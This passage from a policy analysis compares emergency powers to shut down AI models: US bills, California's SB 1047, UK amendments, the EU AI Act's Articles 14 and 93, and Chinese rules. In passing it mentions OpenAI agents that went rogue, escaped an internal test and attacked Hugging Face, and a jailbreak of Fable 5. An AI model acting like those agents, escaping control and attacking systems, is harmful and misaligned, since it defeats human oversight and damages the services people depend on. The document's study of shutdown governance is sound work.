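Neither bill requires an order to state where it applies. Section 8 allows restrictions on particular people, uses or channels of access, so the Secretary could limit an order to one country or one group of servers. He could also repeat the June order's distinction between Americans and foreigners, with the same practical difficulties. The Kill Switch Act allows investigations abroad, but its provisions on orders do not mention territory. Without a territorial limit, an order to an American company to shut down a model would presumably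 cover every copy the company controls, including those that serve users overseas.

### The Emergency Button bills

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, but would let the developer decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This largely removes the risk of a politically motivated shutdown, but it does nothing about a developer that refuses to use a working switch or, like OpenAI for most of the July attack, has not noticed anything wrong.

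On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. He called the bill imperfect but necessary. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, saying Congress should understand the technology better first. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, which Kennedy rejected because he expected another study to cause more delay. Paul's objection blocked only the request for unanimous consent. The Senate did not vote on the substance of the bill, and Kennedy could still try to move it through committee, although The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Paul "officially killed" it.

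Representative Thomas Kean, a Republican from New Jersey, has a separate Emergency Button bill in the House, which the objection in the Senate did not affect. The two bills share a name but may differ in content, and both chambers would have to pass the same text before the president could sign it.

### California's shutdown duty

In 2024, two years before Congress took up the idea of requiring a shutdown capability, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which did not become law. The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all derivatives under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to describe when they would use this power and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

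SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that a customer was using to train or operate a model. The Kill Switch Act and section 8 of the FRONTIER Act don't place this duty on operators. It would have been useful where a developer could not or would not act, provided that the operator was willing to. SB 1047 did not set up an emergency procedure for a state official to order a shutdown. The attorney general would have enforced the law through the courts.

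Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought its requirements should depend more on whether a system was used in a risky setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to maintain an off-switch.

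Newsom acted on AI again on 18 September 2026, issuing an order two days after the exchange between Kennedy and Paul. A governor's order can direct state agencies, including what they buy. Outside a declared emergency, it normally cannot impose the kind of general duty on private developers that SB 1047 contained. Newsom leaves office in early January 2027, and his successor can revoke the order.

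The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says the bill targets SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A future California legislature might still be able to require developers to have the ability to shut down a model, because that duty alone falls outside all three subjects, but it could not also require them to disclose publicly when they would do so. The bill explicitly leaves states free to set rules for the AI they buy, so California could make a tested shutdown procedure a condition of its contracts.

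### Supporters, critics and the problem of abuse

In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, Lieu says that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. A supporter quoted there points out that no law guarantees that companies can turn off their most powerful systems. Several advocacy groups, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, have endorsed the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The bill's sponsors mention both the June suspension and the Hugging Face attack.

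Another supporter in the same press release argues that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in markets where mistakes are costly. That is plausible if the company decides when to use the switch, but a switch that Washington can order it to use may drive away foreign customers, as the European reaction to the loss of Fable 5 suggests.

Disruption is the most practical objection. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bills would not require this, because their duties fall on large AI companies and frontier developers. But a clinic that depends on a frontier model would still lose its software if the model were shut down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about business continuity.

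The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on readiness. The Secretary must also consider milder measures, such as slowing a service, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. Moving users to an earlier version could make a large difference, since Anthropic's customers still had Claude Opus 4.8 in June. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act allows equally narrow restrictions but does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm to users. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor section 8 provides for compensating those users if the order turns out to be mistaken.

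Fox News notes that the Kill Switch Act could give Washington significant new power over the largest AI companies. A president might, for example, use it to punish a developer that had refused a military contract. Supporters can reply that the executive branch can already take a model offline, as the June order showed. A law that requires written findings, sets deadlines and grants a right to a hearing could restrain that power.

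This reply works better for the FRONTIER Act, which would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt to restrict a model on that ground. But an administration could give a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign military would use the model, and the developer would have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The Kill Switch Act would leave the existing export controls in place and add another power.

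If Congress passed both bills unchanged, they would also conflict. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause requires a reference to section 8, which the Kill Switch Act lacks, so a Homeland Security order based in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable. Adding one sentence would fix this, but without it a developer could use the conflict to challenge an urgent order.

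### Prospects after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Kill Switch Act had gained more support by early October, when PolicyRisk listed nine Democrats and two Republicans among the bill's cosponsors, but no recorded vote.

The Senate was no closer to acting. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) describes competing proposals from Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley, who has an AI safety bill. Senators expected none of them to advance. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in mid-September that Congress had essentially lost its chance to legislate before the midterm elections.

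Congress returned after the elections of 3 November for a lame-duck session, in which departing members can still vote. The chip-security measures were attached to the annual defence bill, but by early December neither House shutdown bill appears to have been attached to that bill or a similar one. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

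The majorities elected in November will choose the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a hearing. Both House bills have sponsors from each party, so neither is a party measure, and the argument in the Senate was between two Republicans. The White House may be a larger obstacle. When Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of a wider AI law in June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the administration was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. Supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

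## Shutdown powers in Britain, the European Union and China

Most frontier developers are American, so other governments mainly have power over what is inside their own borders, such as data centres, AI companies' local sales and their customers. In Britain, MPs and peers have tried to give ministers the power to shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency. The European Commission can already have a model taken off the EU market, and Chinese regulators can suspend a public AI service.

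### Alex Sobel's "last-resort powers"

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update Britain's rules for protecting the computer systems behind essential services and extend them to data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a clause that would allow ministers to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. He worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, signed the clause.

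The clause would allow ministers to create the power through regulations, but would not require them to. To use the power under UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of a relevant computer system, and that this posed a "catastrophic risk". That means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

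The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which leaves a serious gap. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on an unreleased model. If they had been running in a data centre near London, the minister might have had no power to stop them.

Sobel's provisions on preparation are better. Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, give the minister a secure communication channel, and hold regular exercises to check that an order "can be received safely and implemented". Failing to do so would be a crime. These duties would also cover sites used for training. The main American shutdown bills do not require a secure channel.

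The MPs' proposed clause would give operators notice and a right to go to the High Court only under a second set of powers, which let the minister close premises or turn off systems when an operator seems to be breaking the rules. The minister would give this notice in writing after acting, "as soon as reasonably practicable". An operator that obeys the first order would get neither notice nor that right under the clause, although it could still seek judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes these protections more generously, reporting that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court.

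If a case reached the High Court under the clause, the judge could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. The minister would also have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

A data centre could reopen only after its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The clause sets no deadline for this and names no one to decide when the operator has done enough. Other tenants of a closed building would presumably have to wait too.

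The Commons debated the clause with more than a dozen others on 16 June, four days after the US government's order on Fable 5, but did not add it to the bill. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), some MPs were more worried about kill switches other countries might control. One said Norway and Denmark had found them in hundreds of buses imported from China.

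### Lord Clement-Jones's version

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar clause in the House of Lords in August. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* quotes him calling it a "vital safety net". His text, in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, also covers AI providers, meaning anyone who deploys an AI system on a substantial scale. They would have the same duties as data centres to install equipment, provide a secure channel and hold exercises. Anyone who failed to do so could go to prison for up to two years.

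His version partly fixes the problem with unreleased models. An emergency could involve any AI system operating from a data centre, whether or not the public could use it. But the minister could order the shutdown of a particular AI system only if it was deployed on a substantial scale. To stop an unreleased model, she would have to shut down the whole data centre.

The new text also contains a drafting mistake. It adds a subsection on prison terms, but the later cross-references still use the old numbering. Read literally, the duty to give notice now refers to the penalties, and the High Court's powers refer to an application under the wrong subsection. The mistake would be easy to correct, but if it remained, lawyers could spend the first days of an emergency arguing over whether an operator had a right to go to court.

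Clement-Jones proposed a separate power for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It would let the institute have a frontier system suspended if the system failed safety standards and its capabilities posed a material risk to the computers behind essential services. The institute could act on a danger that testers found, such as the jailbreak of Fable 5, before it caused damage, whereas the last-resort powers require a compromise first.

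### Would a domestic switch achieve anything?

The British government rejected the idea in September. It argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that a domestic block would not stop development elsewhere. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its headline from a remark that superintelligences "created in the US" would still overwhelm Britain.

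That is a good argument against the AI Security Bill Sobel was also planning, which would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", as TechRadar reports, citing the BBC. A British ban would do little about a laboratory in California. The last-resort powers have a narrower purpose. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says they would help if someone were using British data centres to carry out cyberattacks.

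A domestic shutdown power is useful only when the machines that need to be shut down are in the country. Suppose an agent running on leased machines near London is disrupting British hospitals. Shutting down the building would stop the agent, or at least force it to find other machines, regardless of what American companies were developing. But if the agent were sending its requests to a model in Virginia, that model would keep running even if a minister closed every data centre in Britain.

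Miotti also claims that the amendment would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, but its text doesn't support this. A model still in training will usually not have compromised any essential service, so neither Sobel's nor Clement-Jones's version would let the minister act.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and the company cut off ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy information and age checks. The domestic block put useful pressure on a company that wanted Italian customers. It would have been a poor way to contain a dangerous model, because Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN and OpenAI's work elsewhere continued.

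ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* raises the further objection that a switch would leave British firms as reliant on foreign technology as they were when Fable 5 went offline in June.

### The British government's own powers

The government had meanwhile proposed powers that could have part of the same effect. Under its amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), ministers could direct an essential service to stop using or disable a supplier's products because of a risk to national security, wherever in the world the supplier was based. A minister could therefore tell a power company to stop using an American AI model, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

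Each direction would have to name the recipient, the supplier and the service concerned, state when it takes effect and allow a reasonable time for any action it requires. Ministers could revoke it, but the amendments neither set an expiry date nor specify how a recipient would authenticate it. They would also let ministers forbid the recipient to reveal that the direction exists. An impostor could exploit this, because a company that believes it must keep an order secret is less likely to ask others whether the order is genuine.

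Ministers would first need to make regulations specifying who can receive such directions. In an urgent case they could do so immediately, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approved them.

Clause 43 of the bill may go further. It would let ministers direct regulated organisations, which would include data centres, to deal with risks to national security. This power might be broad enough for ministers to make a data centre operator switch off a tenant's machines. A court would have to decide how far the clause reaches, but it would be better for Parliament to settle the question before an emergency.

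In October the government added its own clause on loss of oversight or control of AI agents. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for refusing. By her account, the clause goes beyond gathering information because ministers could direct developers to run tests, but she does not list a power to order a shutdown. She criticises the clause as too broad, so she would probably have emphasised such a power if she had found one.

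Smith says a foreign developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre used its model, even an open-weight one. She worries that this will make developers slower to release models in Britain. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7% of releases were delayed or withheld in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those delays happened without the new clause, so they don't show its effect.

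The bill was not yet law when Smith wrote on 24 October. She expected it to be debated on 26 October, at the last stage for substantial amendments. Both Houses would still have to agree on the final text.

Ministers already have a much older emergency power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security and existing law may not be enough. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. They lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones. No government has used this power, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. It would be useful to add a similar automatic expiry to the last-resort clause.

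### Two European powers to stop AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can use a "stop" button or a similar procedure to bring them to a halt in a safe state. The article does not require a stop button for governments to use.

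The organisation using the system decides when to stop it. A hospital could halt its own diagnostic software, for example, while the frontier model behind it kept serving other customers. Still, Article 14 would make designers work out in advance what a safe state is. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Under Article 93, the European Commission may "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

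The Act is less clear about what recalling a model would involve. It defines the recall of an AI *system* as getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it, but has no separate definition for models. Recalling a model that customers use through an API would presumably mean disconnecting customers in the EU. A recall could not affect copies of published weights that people had already downloaded.

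### How quickly could the Commission act?

A case might begin with a warning from the independent scientists who advise the Commission. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, could then demand documents and evaluate the model through an API or by examining its source code. It could also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider made promises there, the Commission could make them legally binding.

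This could easily take months, but the Commission may not have to do all of it. The dialogue is optional. Article 93 also requires findings from an evaluation for only one of its measures, a request to reduce a systemic risk. For a withdrawal or recall, it requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate".

The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. If officials already had good evidence, they could probably decide within days, though the Act has no special emergency procedure and nobody has tested this. The provider could challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision would remain in force unless a judge suspended it.

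The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 in its first four months. The Commission could not have used it to stop OpenAI's July tests, even if they had taken place in Ireland, because the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model is released.

### China's binding rules and its guidance

China's most specific binding rules on stopping AI services are mainly about content. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a customer uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn the customer, restrict functions, suspend the account or take similar measures. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the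 case is serious.

These measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there, so they would not cover agents that escaped from an internal test. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the national internet regulator can have it blocked. As in Italy, a block would stop most local users but leave the model running abroad.

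China also has much broader emergency laws. The Cybersecurity Law lets authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area when a major public-security incident requires it, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. The Emergency Response Law lets them restrict the use of equipment, close premises or control an area's electricity supply, depending on the type of emergency. Officials could probably use these laws to shut down a data centre quickly, though neither was written specifically for AI.

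The Emergency Response Law requires measures to be proportionate and to end once the threat is under control. However, officials make that judgement themselves and may be slow to restore service. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, before the Cybersecurity Law existed, the authorities cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months.

The documents that deal most directly with loss of control are not binding, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, recommends keeping AI under human control. The national cybersecurity standards committee has also issued a practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services.

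China's mandatory national standards have the prefix GB, and its recommended ones have GB/T. The main standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654, is recommended, but companies have good reason to follow it because officials draw on such standards when they assess a service before its public launch.

### Authentication, reach and restoration

| | Clement-Jones's last-resort clause | EU, Article 93 | China, generative AI measures |
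|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal without government support | In force | In force |
| What the authority can stop | Data centres and widely deployed AI systems | A general-purpose model's availability in the EU | Services to the public in mainland China |
| How the recipient knows the order is genuine | Secure channel and regular exercises; no technical standard | Formal decision; no special emergency channel | No method specified |
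| Reach abroad | Unclear for systems running overseas | Foreign providers, but only for the EU market | Blocking of foreign services |
| Restoration | After incident reporting and repairs; no deadline | No timetable or fixed criteria | No timetable or fixed criteria |

Clement-Jones's clause is the strongest of the three on authentication, but it requires each operator and provider to supply its own secure channel. A government duty officer could therefore have to understand dozens of different systems in an emergency. A common format would be easier to test. In the EU, foreign providers of general-purpose models must generally appoint a representative there, so the Commission should at least know whom to contact.

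Suppose an American developer serves Europe from data centres near London and Dublin, and criminals start using its model to attack British hospitals. If the minister closed only the London site, the developer's software might send the criminals' requests to Dublin. She could instead order the developer to shut down the model, but the developer might dispute whether a British order covered machines in Ireland. The Commission would have to follow its own procedure, and even if the model were withdrawn from the EU market, the Dublin machines might keep serving customers elsewhere. It would be quickest for the developer to close the criminals' accounts at both sites.

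Restoring the service could be just as awkward. If both authorities had acted, the developer might convince the British minister that it had fixed the fault while the Commission was still examining the evidence, so customers in London would get the model back before those in Dublin. The authorities could avoid some of this delay by agreeing beforehand to accept the same test results, while still making separate decisions.
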